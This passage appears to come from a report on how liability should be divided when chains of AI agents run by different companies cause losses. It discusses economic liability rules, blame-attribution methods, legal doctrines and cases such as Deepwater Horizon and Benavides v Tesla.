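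Gudmundsson and colleagues use the term "disruptor" for the first firm to fail. When B's agent misreads the bank details and C's agent sends the money, B is the disruptor and C is the last actor.

The liability rule sets out in advance what each firm pays for each possible disruptor. Liability is strict, the payments must add up to the total loss, and a firm that has already done its part successfully pays nothing. The aim is to minimise total spending on preparation plus expected losses.

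Suppose that at this efficient level of spending, firm 2 succeeds 80% of the time when firm 1 has delivered, and firm 3 succeeds 90% of the time when firm 2 has delivered. If firm 1 fails, the losses are $130. If firm 1 succeeds, there is still a 20% chance that firm 2 fails and causes $120 of losses, and an 8% chance that firm 2 succeeds but firm 3 fails and causes $100. The expected loss is then $24 + $8, or $32. Firm 1's failure therefore raises the expected loss by $98, so firm 1 should pay $98.

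The general formula works backwards from the end of the chain. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that firm *i* succeeds if it spends efficiently and the firms before it have succeeded. The disruptor's payment, which Gudmundsson and colleagues call its direct liability, is

*D<sub>i</sub>* = *L<sub>i</sub>* + *q*<sub>*i*+1</sub>*D*<sub>*i*+1</sub>

The last firm pays for its own loss, so *D*<sub>3</sub> is $100. *D*<sub>2</sub> is $20 + 0.9 × $100 = $110, and *D*<sub>1</sub> is $10 + 0.8 × $110 = $98.

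Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that firms spend efficiently if and only if direct liabilities follow this formula. A firm's spending changes the chance that it will be the disruptor, but it can't change whether an earlier firm fails. How much it spends therefore depends only on its direct liability, not on what it pays after another firm's failure. When its direct liability equals the net harm of its failure, the firm saves as much by preventing that failure as the group does.

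That leaves $32 to pay when firm 1 fails. Charging it to firm 1 would make firm 1 spend too much on preparation, so firms 2 and 3 have to pay it, even though neither had a chance to deliver. Gudmundsson and colleagues call these payments indirect liability and argue that they are also fair, because the later firms might have failed anyway.

Efficiency determines only the total, $32. To divide it, Gudmundsson and colleagues add the condition that a firm's indirect liability should be the same whichever earlier firm failed. Firm *j* then pays (1 − *q<sub>j</sub>*)*D<sub>j</sub>*, its chance of failing multiplied by what it would have paid as the disruptor. Firm 2 therefore pays 0.2 × $110 = $22, and firm 3 pays 0.1 × $100 = $10.

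| First to fail | Firm 1 pays | Firm 2 pays | Firm 3 pays | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | $98 | $22 | $10 | $130 |
| Firm 2 | $0 | $110 | $10 | $120 |
| Firm 3 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

This division also gives firms no reason to hope that others fail. If firm 1 fails, firm 3 pays $10. If firms 1 and 2 both succeed, firm 3 has a 10% chance of paying $100, which is also $10 on average. Firm 2 likewise expects to pay $22 whether firm 1 succeeds or fails.

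The case for indirect liability depends on requiring the firms to cover the whole loss between them. If the law left the last $32 with whoever suffered it, all three firms would spend exactly as much on preparation as before. The efficiency argument therefore determines what the disruptor should pay, but it supports charging the later firms only if victims must receive full compensation.

### Why a visible point of failure helps

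Holmstrom's team could not share its output efficiently because nobody could tell who had made too little effort. Effort is also hidden in the model of Gudmundsson and colleagues, but everyone can see where the chain broke. When firm 1 fails, the group's expected loss rises by $98, and firm 1 alone pays the whole increase. Each firm can therefore face the full consequences of its own failure without the total payments ever exceeding the loss.

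If investigators could see only that the customer had received nothing, the three firms would again face the problem Holmstrom described. The efficient rule therefore works only as well as investigators can identify the first failure. Experiments are needed to show how well they can do this for chains of AI agents.

### How disruptor-pays can waste money

Gudmundsson and colleagues show that there is no limit to the waste possible under "disruptor-pays", a rule that may seem simpler because it charges the disruptor for everything.

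The proof uses a long chain in which almost all the damage comes at the end. In a chain of ten firms, for example, the first nine might cause hardly any direct loss, while a failure by the tenth costs $1 million. Each percentage point of reliability costs a firm slightly less than $10,000, so near-certain success costs it almost $1 million.

Under disruptor-pays, firm 1 owes slightly more than $1 million if it fails. Each percentage point of reliability costs slightly less than it saves the firm, so the firm buys nearly all of them. Firm 2 is then almost certain to get its turn. It would owe the same amount if it failed, so it makes the same choice, as does every firm down to the tenth. Together, they spend nearly $10 million to protect $1 million. If none of them had spent anything, they would have lost only about $1 million. With a hundred firms, the spending would approach $100 million.

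Under the efficient rule, firm 1 pays only for the part of the loss that its success would have prevented. In this chain, reliability costs so much that it is best if every firm spends almost nothing on it. The later firms would then almost certainly fail, so firm 1's success would prevent very little of the loss and its liability would be close to zero.

The proof holds only if the chain is long and reliability is very expensive. In the invoice chain, B's check is cheap, so overspending is not a risk. Under disruptor-pays, B would be liable for its own misreadings and only B would check, which is the best possible outcome.

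The gap between disruptor-pays and the efficient rule also depends on how reliable the later agents are. Suppose a chain has ten agents and a single loss at the end. If each of the nine later agents succeeds 99% of the time under efficient care, the first should pay 91% of the loss when it fails. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the first should pay 39%. Charging the disruptor for the whole loss is therefore nearly efficient in a short chain of reliable agents, but it overcharges the disruptor more as the chain gets longer or the later agents get less reliable.

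Charging firms too little can also cause unlimited waste. Gudmundsson and colleagues give the example of a rule that makes each firm pay only for its own link. The table compares the rules for the three-firm chain when firm 1 fails first.

| Rule | Firm 1 pays | Firm 2 pays | Firm 3 pays | Firm 1's spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule | $98 | $22 | $10 | Right amount |
| Disruptor-pays | $130 | $0 | $0 | Too much |
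| Fixed fraction, λ = ½ | $70 | $10 | $50 | Too little |
| Upstream equal sharing | $53.30 | $43.30 | $33.30 | Too little |
| Each pays for its own link | $10 | $20 | $100 | Far too little |
| Last-actor rule | $0 | $0 | $130 | None |

The last-actor rule does worst. Firm 1 pays nothing if it fails, so it spends nothing on care and is certain to fail. Firm 3 must pay $130 however careful it is, so it also spends nothing.

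In this model, care matters most at the start of the chain, because later preparation is wasted if an earlier firm fails. Gudmundsson and colleagues simulated 10,000 chains of eight firms that could all buy reliability at the same price, with losses drawn at random between 1 and 100. On average, efficient spending and direct liability both fell from the first firm to the last, while indirect liability stayed roughly constant.

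### Where the chain model fits AI agents badly

The last-actor rule does so badly partly because no firm in the model can repair an earlier failure, whereas an AI agent sometimes can. C's agent could check the account number before paying, and A's orchestrator could compare it with the invoice. The efficient rule gives neither A nor C a reason to check, because what a later firm pays after someone else's failure doesn't depend on whether it tried to catch the mistake. The model is therefore much better suited to a chain in which an agent crashes or returns nothing than to one that passes on plausible errors. For plausible errors, Shavell's analysis of a second party who can respond to the first is a better guide.

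Errors of this kind also hide where the chain failed. B's agent reported its task as completed, and the first visible sign of trouble was a payment to a stranger. If an arbitrator charged the first agent that *visibly* failed, C would pay, and the rule would become the last-actor rule.

The formula also requires information that may not exist. Calculating the direct liabilities requires knowing every possible loss and how reliable each firm would be if it spent efficiently. Gudmundsson and colleagues suggest using ordinary fault rates as a substitute, so that a 10% risk of failure by firm 3 would make its success weight 0.9. A factory may have years of fault records, but an orchestrator that found an agent through its card a minute ago has none. An agent's old fault rate may also no longer apply once its operator has changed the underlying model.

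In the model, a firm either succeeds or fails, and once the earlier firms have succeeded, its chance of success depends only on its own spending. Chains of AI agents don't fit this model as well, because an orchestrator can give an instruction that is vague without being wrong, and this can make the next agent's mistake more likely. Under the rule, the orchestrator would count as successful and the next agent as the disruptor.

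Orchestrators often assign several parts of a task at the same time, so the agents don't form a single line. Gudmundsson and colleagues extend their rule to chains that branch like a tree. They expect the formula for direct liability to carry over when two firms both supply a third, but it is no longer clear how to divide the rest of the liability. If one of two parallel firms fails, someone also has to find out whether the other succeeded before deciding what it owes.

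Finally, everyone in the model can pay. Gudmundsson and colleagues mention a case in which this wasn't true. Takata supplied defective airbags to carmakers around the world and filed for bankruptcy, and the carmakers covered part of the recall costs.

### When an agent chooses where the loss goes

An orchestrator decides which agents to use, a choice that the chain model leaves out. A newer model, in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) by Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, comes closer to including it. In this model, each firm in a network has contracts with several others. A shock forces the first firm to cancel one of its contracts. The firm that loses out must then cancel one of its own, and so on until the cancellations reach an end customer. Every cancellation has a known cost, and the aim is for the firms to choose the path with the lowest total.

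Charging each firm only for the loss it directly causes doesn't work. Suppose the first firm can cancel one contract, which causes an $11 loss and has no further effects, or another, which causes a $10 loss and leads to nine more cancellations that lose $10 each. If the firm pays only for the direct loss, it saves $1 by choosing the second, and the total loss is $100 instead of $11. Dividing the total loss equally among the firms on the chosen path generally fails too.

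Gudmundsson and colleagues look for rules that meet four conditions:

- The firms' own interests lead them to the cheapest paths and to no others.
- Payments depend only on losses that actually occurred, because nobody can easily verify what would have happened on another path.
- No pair of firms can gain if one of them changes its choice and they share the benefit.
- If all losses double, all payments double.

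Only fixed-weight rules meet all four conditions. Under these rules, each firm pays a set percentage of the total loss, whichever path the loss takes, and that percentage must be above zero for every firm that has a choice to make.

The first part of the proof considers two paths with the same total loss. The firm that chooses between them must pay the same either way, or it would always avoid one of them. Every other firm must also pay the same either way, or it could bribe the firm that chooses. Gudmundsson and colleagues then change the losses in small steps to show that payments depend only on the total loss, not on where along the path the losses fell. The fourth condition makes each payment proportional to that total.

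A firm therefore pays towards losses from paths it wasn't on. Gudmundsson and colleagues suggest setting the percentages by counting paths. Every possible path gets an equal part of the liability, the firms on it divide that part equally, and the end customers pay nothing. If an orchestrator hires one of twenty specialist agents for each task, its operator would pay half of every loss under this method. The operator of each specialist would pay 2.5%, whether or not its agent worked on the task.

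In a simulated supply network of 90 firms, charging firms only for direct losses produced total losses about 50% higher than the path-counting rule did. Seventy-four firms did better under path counting. The other 16 tended to be central distributors, which the rule charges heavily because they lie on many paths. Payments also varied much less from one failure to the next under path counting, so the rule worked somewhat like insurance.

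The model captures a real risk with orchestrators. If an orchestrator's operator is responsible only for the orchestrator's own step, the orchestrator may pick a cheap agent without regard to the losses that agent will cause later in the chain. Bearing a share of the total loss gives the operator a reason to care about the whole chain.

But choosing a path costs the firms in the model nothing, which is why even a small share makes them choose well. Good agents usually cost more than bad ones. Suppose a better specialist charges $40 more per task and reduces expected losses by $60. Hiring it would save the group $20. The orchestrator's operator, with a 50% weight, would have to spend $40 to reduce its own expected payment by $30, so it would keep the worse specialist. The specialists have even less reason to spend money on checks, since each pays only 2.5% of the losses that its own mistakes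 cause. Fixed weights therefore cause dilution, as equal sharing does in the invoice chain.

The rule also requires every firm in the network to agree to it before anything goes wrong. A platform with a fixed membership could make agreement a condition of joining. It is hard to see how an orchestrator that finds agents on the open web could do the same, or why the operator of an agent the orchestrator never hired would agree to pay.

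Another rule also leads firms to the cheapest path. Each firm on the path pays the extra loss that its choice caused compared with its best alternative, and the first firm also pays the unavoidable loss. An orchestrator would pay the difference in loss between the agent it chose and the best one available. Gudmundsson and colleagues reject the rule because it depends on losses that never occurred. To apply it here, someone would have to work out how the agents that the orchestrator passed over would have done the job.

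### Dividing blame by contribution

Other researchers work out how much blame each party deserves from what it contributed to the outcome. Many of them use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains or costs of a joint activity. The calculation covers every order in which the parties could join the activity one at a time. Each party's share is the additional loss that becomes possible when it joins, averaged over those orders.

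Dehez and Ferey applied this approach to tort law in 2013. In their problem, as van den Brink and colleagues describe it, several people commit wrongful acts in sequence, and each act makes the next one possible. In the three-firm chain, the $100 loss requires all three firms. It falls on whichever firm joins last, and each is last equally often, so each pays a third. The $20 loss requires firms 1 and 2, which pay half each, and firm 1 pays the $10 alone. Firms 1, 2 and 3 therefore pay $53.30, $43.30 and $33.30, the same as under upstream equal sharing.

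However, someone has to decide which firms were necessary for each loss before calculating the Shapley value. If firm 1 and the firm that directly caused a loss are enough to produce it, without the firms between them, the same method gives $70, $10 and $50, which is the fixed-fraction rule with λ = ½. For Dehez and Ferey's version, a court would need to know the order of the acts, the damage that each directly caused and which acts were wrongful. Deciding which acts were wrongful brings back the question of fault that positional rules are meant to avoid.

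*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) applies similar ideas to software agents that work together over many steps. It defines the total blame as the gap between how well the agents performed and how well they could have performed. Each agent has a policy, which gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. To measure how much a group of agents could have improved the result, the paper keeps the other agents' policies fixed and finds the best policies for the group. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the total gap among the individual agents.

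This can weaken an agent's incentive to improve the team's performance. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that an agent can receive more blame for doing so. For example, agent 1 can hand its work to agent 2 for checking, which produces a result worth 10 if agent 2 checks it and 0 if it doesn't. Agent 1 can instead use a simpler method that produces a result worth 2 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 never checks.

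If agent 1 hands over the work, the team gets 0 and falls short by 10. Agent 1 could have added 2 by itself, while agent 2 could have added all 10, so the Shapley value gives agent 1 1 point of blame and agent 2 the other 9. If agent 1 uses the simpler method, the team gets 2 and falls short by 8. Neither agent could have improved that result alone, so each receives 4 points. Agent 1's blame therefore rises from 1 point to 4 when it works around a careless partner, even though the team is better off. A liability rule based on this measure would discourage operators from guarding against other operators' weaknesses.

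The alternatives that Triantafyllou and colleagues study have other problems. The Banzhaf index, which gives every possible group equal weight instead of averaging over orders, can assign more blame than there is to divide. Blaming each agent for what it alone could have improved never penalises better performance, but it can also assign too much in total. It may assign almost no blame when only a joint change would have helped, and in the example with the simpler method it assigns none for a shortfall of 8. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a new method that avoids penalising better performance but leaves some of the blame unassigned.

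All these methods require each agent's policy and the best joint policy, but no one is likely to have either for a chain of language models run by different companies. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore also consider policies that an investigator has only estimated. They suggest that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, following the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their experiments, the methods that assigned more of the blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty. If a court followed the same principle, victims would bear more of the loss when records were poor.

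None of these scores takes account of what an agent knew when it acted. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, include this by describing the whole interaction as a tree of possible moves and marking the situations that each player can't tell apart. They then define three kinds of responsibility for a bad outcome:

- **Forward responsibility** belongs to a group that could have guaranteed, from the start, that the outcome would never happen.
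- **Strategic responsibility** belongs to a group that, at some point in what actually happened, knew enough to be able to guarantee avoiding the outcome.
- **Causal responsibility** belongs to a group that would have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else behaved as they did, even if the group couldn't have known this. It matches the lawyers' but-for test.

In each case, the group must have no unnecessary members. Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value to turn the responsibility of groups into shares for individuals.

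Looking at groups helps assign blame when two parties each do enough to cause the harm. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, neither could have prevented the death by holding fire alone, but together they could have. Baier and colleagues therefore hold both equally responsible. The same reasoning would apply to two agents that each leak the same password.

The result also depends on how one describes the bad outcome. If the bad outcome in the invoice chain is that money went to a stranger, C's agent could have prevented it by refusing to pay, so C bears strategic responsibility even if it had no way to check the account number. If the bad outcome is that the supplier didn't receive its money, refusing to pay would not have helped, so C bears no strategic responsibility if it had no way to check. Burgess's argument that the last agent is always free to refuse works only for the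 first description.

Baier and colleagues prove that a computer can test a group's responsibility efficiently once it has the tree. For a chain of AI agents, drawing the tree is harder than running the test. An investigator would have to list the moves open to each agent and work out what each could tell from its inputs. For causal responsibility, the investigator would also need each agent's strategy, including what it would have done in situations that never arose. A log records only what the agents did in one run. The operators could estimate the rest by rerunning their agents on altered inputs, if they still had the same versions and were willing to cooperate.

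## What courts have done when several parties act in sequence

Courts have always had to assign blame without a full list of the moves open to each party. For more than two centuries, English and American judges have been deciding cases about people who act one after another, and they have tried versions of all three default rules.

The cases are good evidence of which rules judges and juries can apply with the facts they usually have, and of where those rules cause trouble. They are weak evidence of whether a rule makes anyone more careful, because courts don't see the accidents a rule prevented and most disputes settle before a court decides them.

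### Blaming the last wrongdoer

The "last wrongdoer" rule is the closest courts have come to a last-actor rule. Abraham and White, in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*, trace it to *Vicars v Wilcocks*, an English case of 1806. The defendant falsely accused a worker of taking a landowner's property without permission. The landowner wrongly dismissed the worker, who sued the defendant and lost. Lawyers took the case to mean that when two people wrongfully contribute to one injury, only the last to act is liable. The rule was attractive because it offered certainty, since only one party would ever have to pay.

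By the 1870s, defenders of the rule were instead arguing that the last wrong was the real cause of the harm. This argument weakened the rule, because the earlier wrong is usually a cause too. In an 1872 English case, a company's carelessness with a gas main let gas fill a shop, and the gas exploded when someone carried in a lighted candle. The court still held the company liable. That same year, a Massachusetts court wrote that a third person's act does not excuse the first wrongdoer "if such act ought to have been foreseen".

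American courts still use roughly this test. They call a later act that frees the earlier party from liability a superseding cause, and a foreseeable act normally isn't one. In the invoice chain, it was foreseeable that a payment agent would pay whatever account number it received, so C's payment would not free B from liability.

A later act can still free the earlier party from liability if a court finds that act surprising enough. In a 1962 New York case, a company sold heated blocks for warming people who had been out in extreme cold. The warning on the label was inadequate, but the company had also run a course that taught firefighters to keep the insulation on. One of them forgot and burned a victim with an uninsulated block. The court held that the firefighter's carelessness superseded the company's. B could try the same argument if C's agent had paid despite a warning that the account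 name didn't match the supplier's.

With AI agents, it is harder to say what a company should have foreseen. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Much depends on how generally a court describes the failure. B could have predicted that its agent would misread some digits, but not that it would misread that particular digit on that invoice. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that the general description can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't help a court divide fault among several parties.

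The doctrine of last clear chance also put the loss on the last party, but its narrower purpose was to help victims whose own carelessness had contributed to the accident. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, such victims usually recovered nothing. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey tethered on a public highway, and the defendant's servant drove a wagon and horses into it. The owner won, even though leaving the donkey there was careless. Lawyers later built the doctrine on this result. It let careless victims who could no longer escape the danger recover in full if the defendant could still have avoided the accident and carelessly failed to.

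Commentators struggled to justify the last clear chance doctrine. They first said that the last careless party was the true cause of the accident, but both parties' carelessness had contributed to it. In 1908 the legal scholar Francis Bohlen conceded that the focus on the last act was arbitrary and defended the doctrine as a matter of policy. It mainly softened the harsh rule that a careless victim could recover nothing. Once courts could instead reduce the victim's damages by a percentage, they no longer needed the doctrine, and most of the American courts that have considered the question have abolished it.

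Last clear chance is therefore a poor precedent for making C pay. Courts applied the doctrine when both the victim and the injurer had been careless, but the customer in the invoice chain did nothing wrong. The chance also had to be clear, meaning that the defendant knew of the danger or would have noticed it with proper attention. C's agent had the last chance to stop the payment, but nothing in its instructions pointed to an error.

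### Answering for someone else's mistake

The law has several ways to hold one party liable for harm that another party directly caused, and a rule holding orchestrators liable could draw on any of them. The best known is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for harm its employees cause on the job, even if it chose and supervised them well. In an example from Gabison and Xian, a taxi company's driver hits a pedestrian while carrying a passenger, and the pedestrian can sue both the driver and the company. An employer is not liable if the employee had abandoned the job for personal purposes, which lawyers call a frolic, but it remains liable for harm caused during a minor detour.

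A client that hires an independent contractor, however, is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness if it specifies a result and leaves the contractor to decide how to achieve it. To decide whether someone is an independent contractor, courts look at the contract and at how much control the client had. The ability to control the work can be enough to rule out contractor status, even if the client never used it.

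When an orchestrator and a remote agent belong to different companies, their relationship looks more like that of client and contractor. A's orchestrator requests the bank details but cannot see or direct how B's agent reads them. A would therefore not be vicariously liable for the misread digit on ordinary principles, even if a court rejected the objection that an AI agent cannot commit a wrong.

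Despite the exception for contractors, a client can be liable for a contractor's carelessness if the work is unusually dangerous, or if the law doesn't let the client hand its duty to anyone else, as with the hospital trust. Gabison and Xian think that if chains of agents harm outsiders too often, courts may start to treat running one as a risky activity and apply strict liability. That would be a large step for ordinary office work such as paying invoices, since courts have mostly kept this category for activities like handling explosives.

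A client or employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising others. Gabison and Xian illustrate negligent hiring with a 1951 case from Washington, DC, about a delivery man with a known drinking problem who assaulted a customer in the customer's home. For negligent supervision, they use a 1987 case about an auction house that hired ex-convicts as security guards and failed to control them when they threw customers out. In both cases, the employer had some warning. An orchestrator that picks an agent from its card may have no history to check, and courts have not yet said how much checking is reasonable before delegating work. Gabison and Xian expect the answer to depend on the risk, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials would need more supervision than one that books a holiday.

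Product liability law deals with a similar problem through the component parts doctrine. Under the 1998 Restatement on products, a summary of American law by the lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute, the supplier of a part is liable if the part is defective and the defect causes harm. If the part is sound and the danger comes only from how another company built it into a larger product, the supplier is liable only if it played a substantial role in that work. The company that sells the finished product is liable for defects in the whole.

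Applied to agents, this doctrine would place some of the blame on the orchestrator. A would be liable for designing a chain with no check on account numbers. B would be liable if its reader was defective, but not just because A used a sound reader badly.

In *Air and Liquid Systems v DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered manufacturers that had sold the navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work. The navy had added the asbestos later. The Court held that under maritime law a manufacturer must warn of the danger if its product requires the added part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. An orchestrator that cannot do its job without other companies' agents is in a similar position, and its operator is often the only company that knows what the combination will be.

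All of this applies only if an agent is a product. Gabison and Xian report that American courts decide case by case whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, the customer usually has to prove negligence.

### Dividing the loss by fault

Under comparative fault, a court gives each careless party a percentage of the blame. According to Abraham and White, 46 American states let a careless victim recover part of the loss, although more than half of all states allow no recovery if the victim was more negligent than the defendant.

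How much each company pays depends on the liability rule as well as its percentage of fault. Suppose a jury finds A 20%, B 70% and C 10% at fault for the customer's $10,000 loss. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so A pays $2,000. Under joint and several liability, A may have to pay the full $10,000 and then claim contribution from B and C.

How much A gets back depends on the state. Some states divide the bill by fault, so A would recover $7,000 from B and $1,000 from C. In others each defendant bears an equal share, even after a trial about fault, so A would recover $3,333 from each. B would then pay less than half of what its percentage implies. States differ so much on these questions that Abraham and White doubt there is any single principle behind comparative fault.

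One of the largest divisions of this kind followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010, a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 people on the drilling rig and started a huge oil spill. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, and Halliburton had cemented the well. In September 2014, Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, ruled that BP was 67% at fault, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%. He found BP reckless and the other two negligent. One important reason was that BP's and Transocean's staff had accepted the result of a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed, and carried on despite abnormal readings.

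These shares did not follow the order in which the companies had acted. Halliburton's cement came early and Transocean's crew were at the controls at the end, but BP received the largest share because it had run the project and made the riskiest decisions. A rule blaming only the orchestrator would also have singled out BP, but would have held it responsible for everything. The percentages did not settle who would finally pay, because Barbier had already ruled in 2012 that the drilling contract required BP to cover much of what Transocean might owe to people harmed by the oil, though not punitive damages or civil penalties.

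*Benavides v Tesla* is closer to the subject of AI agents, because the jury had to divide fault between a person and the maker of an automated system. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the accident. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

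McGee settled a separate lawsuit (Fortune, 2025), and the trial concerned only Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control in Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but Judge Beth Bloom held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she gave weight to his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision.

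An order that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) issued before the trial sets out the criticisms that Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, made of Autopilot:

- Drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for. General Motors and Ford limited their systems to controlled highways, and federal accident investigators had recommended that Tesla add safeguards of this kind. Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have done so.
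- It judged whether drivers were paying attention from the force of their hands on the steering wheel. Tesla said the car had detected McGee's hands during the 20 seconds before the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that this showed how little the sensor revealed about his attention.
- It detected the edge of the road, a stop sign and a pedestrian, but neither warned McGee nor braked.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million, far more than the victims' total compensation, even though it bore only a third of the blame.

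Juries don't explain their percentages, but the evidence suggests why McGee's carelessness did not free Tesla from blame. Attention monitoring and automatic braking were supposed to address the danger of distracted drivers, so his mistake was foreseeable. It may also have mattered that the victims in *Benavides* were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the person suing in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash was a driver who had been drinking, and that jury did not blame Tesla at all.

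Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce support Tesla. They argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a reasonably safe product does not become defective because a reckless person misuses it. They also predict that companies will leave out new safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

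The trial could not test that prediction, because the evidence was about what Tesla built before 2019, not what carmakers would do after paying damages. The verdict shows that a jury can divide fault between a careless person and the maker of an automated system that should have guarded against carelessness. We would need a study of manufacturers' later choices to know whether dividing fault this way improves safety.

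BP and McGee each happened to receive 67% of the fault. BP was in charge of the operation, while McGee was the last person who could have prevented the crash. Courts that compare fault have no fixed preference for the party at either end of a sequence, so their decisions are more flexible than a rule based on position but much harder for an operator to predict.

### When similar sequences get opposite results

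Abraham and White argue that, despite centuries of cases, courts give inconsistent answers about who pays when one careless act follows another. American courts use several separate doctrines for such sequences, and some of them conflict.

| Doctrine | First careless act | Second careless act | Who bears the later harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement | Someone lends a car to a visibly drunk person | The borrower hits a pedestrian | Lender and borrower are both liable |
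| Aggravation | A driver injures a pedestrian | A doctor makes the injury worse | The driver is liable, and the doctor may be too |
| Avoidable consequences | A driver injures a pedestrian | The pedestrian ignores the doctor's advice, which makes the injury worse | The pedestrian |
| Last clear chance (mostly abolished) | An owner leaves a donkey on the road | A driver runs into it | The driver |

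The second and third rows conflict most clearly. In both, a driver injures someone, and another person's carelessness or the victim's own then makes the injury worse. The driver pays for the extra harm if a doctor was careless, but not if the victim was. Comparative fault could have removed this difference by assigning the careless victim a percentage of the fault, but most states still refuse all damages for harm that the victim could reasonably have avoided. In 2022, a motion at the American Law Institute to adopt comparative fault for these cases lost by 33 votes to 36.

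States also disagree about seat belts, because the victim's carelessness comes before the crash. Some states ignore a victim's failure to wear one. Others deny compensation for any injury that a belt would have prevented, and a third group reduces compensation by a percentage.

Abraham and White consider several justifications for treating the patient and the doctor differently and reject them all. Foreseeability doesn't explain the difference, because a patient who ignores advice is as foreseeable as a doctor who makes a mistake. The timing of the driver's wrong doesn't explain it either, because that wrong was complete before either of them acted. They expect the conflict to last because lawyers on appeal want to win under the doctrine that governs their case and rarely have a reason to ask the court to reconcile it with another.

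The conflict could matter a great deal in an agent chain, because a company can be both a link in the chain and a victim, and B's liability for the same mistake could depend on who sues. Suppose the bank alerts A to the wrong payment in time to recall the money, but A ignores the alert. If the customer sues B, a court might treat A as a second careless party, like the doctor, and hold B liable for the full loss. If A has already refunded the customer and sues B for its own loss, the court might treat A like the careless patient, and A would recover nothing for the money it could have saved.

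### Fitting AI agents into the old categories

Legal scholars have begun to apply this law to AI agents, often by asking which human relationship most resembles the one between an AI agent and its user. Gabison and Xian treat that relationship as one between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI system agrees to deliver a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. It hires one company to fly the cake to Utah and another to carry it from the airport by drone. The drone malfunctions, and the cake falls on a bystander.

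Gabison and Xian think courts dislike making each company pay for its own contribution to the harm, because the contributions are hard to estimate. When courts cannot separate the causes, they apply joint and several liability instead. If a system is opaque enough, courts may also infer carelessness from the accident itself, which would bring negligence close to strict liability.

This would help the bystander, but she might sue one company only because it was the richest, and that company could be left with the whole loss if it could not prove the others' fault in a second lawsuit. Another weakness of Gabison and Xian's discussion of vicarious liability is that it assumes the principal has enough control over the agent. When the agents belong to different companies, the companies would dispute who had that control.

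Gabison and Xian also warn that making only the orchestrator liable gives no incentive to improve the agents below it. This warning is too strong when A can pay B to check its work or can switch to a better reader. It is more convincing when A found B's agent through its card and may never use it again.

Yao would have courts classify a harmful step using the record of what happened between a person and an agent. A court would ask whether a human set the overall goal, whether the recorded steps connect that goal to the harm, whether the agent had permission for the step, and whether it did something high-risk without asking for confirmation. Yao compares an agent that chose a harmful way to pursue an authorised goal to an independent contractor. A user who set only the goal would generally not be liable, and the company that developed or deployed the agent without suitable limits would be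 responsible. If the agent pursued a new goal of its own, Yao compares its conduct to a frolic. The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao leaves chains of several agents for later work, and the invoice example shows why they are difficult. B's agent chose how to read the invoice, so the comparison with a contractor suggests that B is liable. A is a user of B's agent, which suggests that A should not be liable for B's methods. But A also supplies a service that moves customers' money without asking for confirmation, and Yao would count that against A.

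Making liability depend on control also creates a danger. Kolt quotes the legal writer Matthew Oliver, who warned that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Yao's framework reduces this danger by shifting liability to developers and deployers, and by letting a court assign some fault to a user who knowingly gave an agent very broad authority. Some danger remains in a chain, where A could reduce its control by passing the work to a remote agent.

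The companies most likely to be sued also control the logs that Yao's approach relies on, so Yao would have courts hold missing or selective records against the company that should have kept them. For chains of agents, this may be the most useful part of the proposal. If B had no record of what its agent returned, a court could presume that the agent had misread the digit, which gives B a reason to keep good logs. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against the results of real cases.

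Kolt proposes that the law consider which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to remedy it. A court could look at who had access to safety test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the technical and financial means to act. This avoids rewarding a company for giving up control it could have kept. Considering who could have prevented the harm is similar to the economists' idea of the cheapest cost avoider, and considering resources deals with operators that cannot pay.

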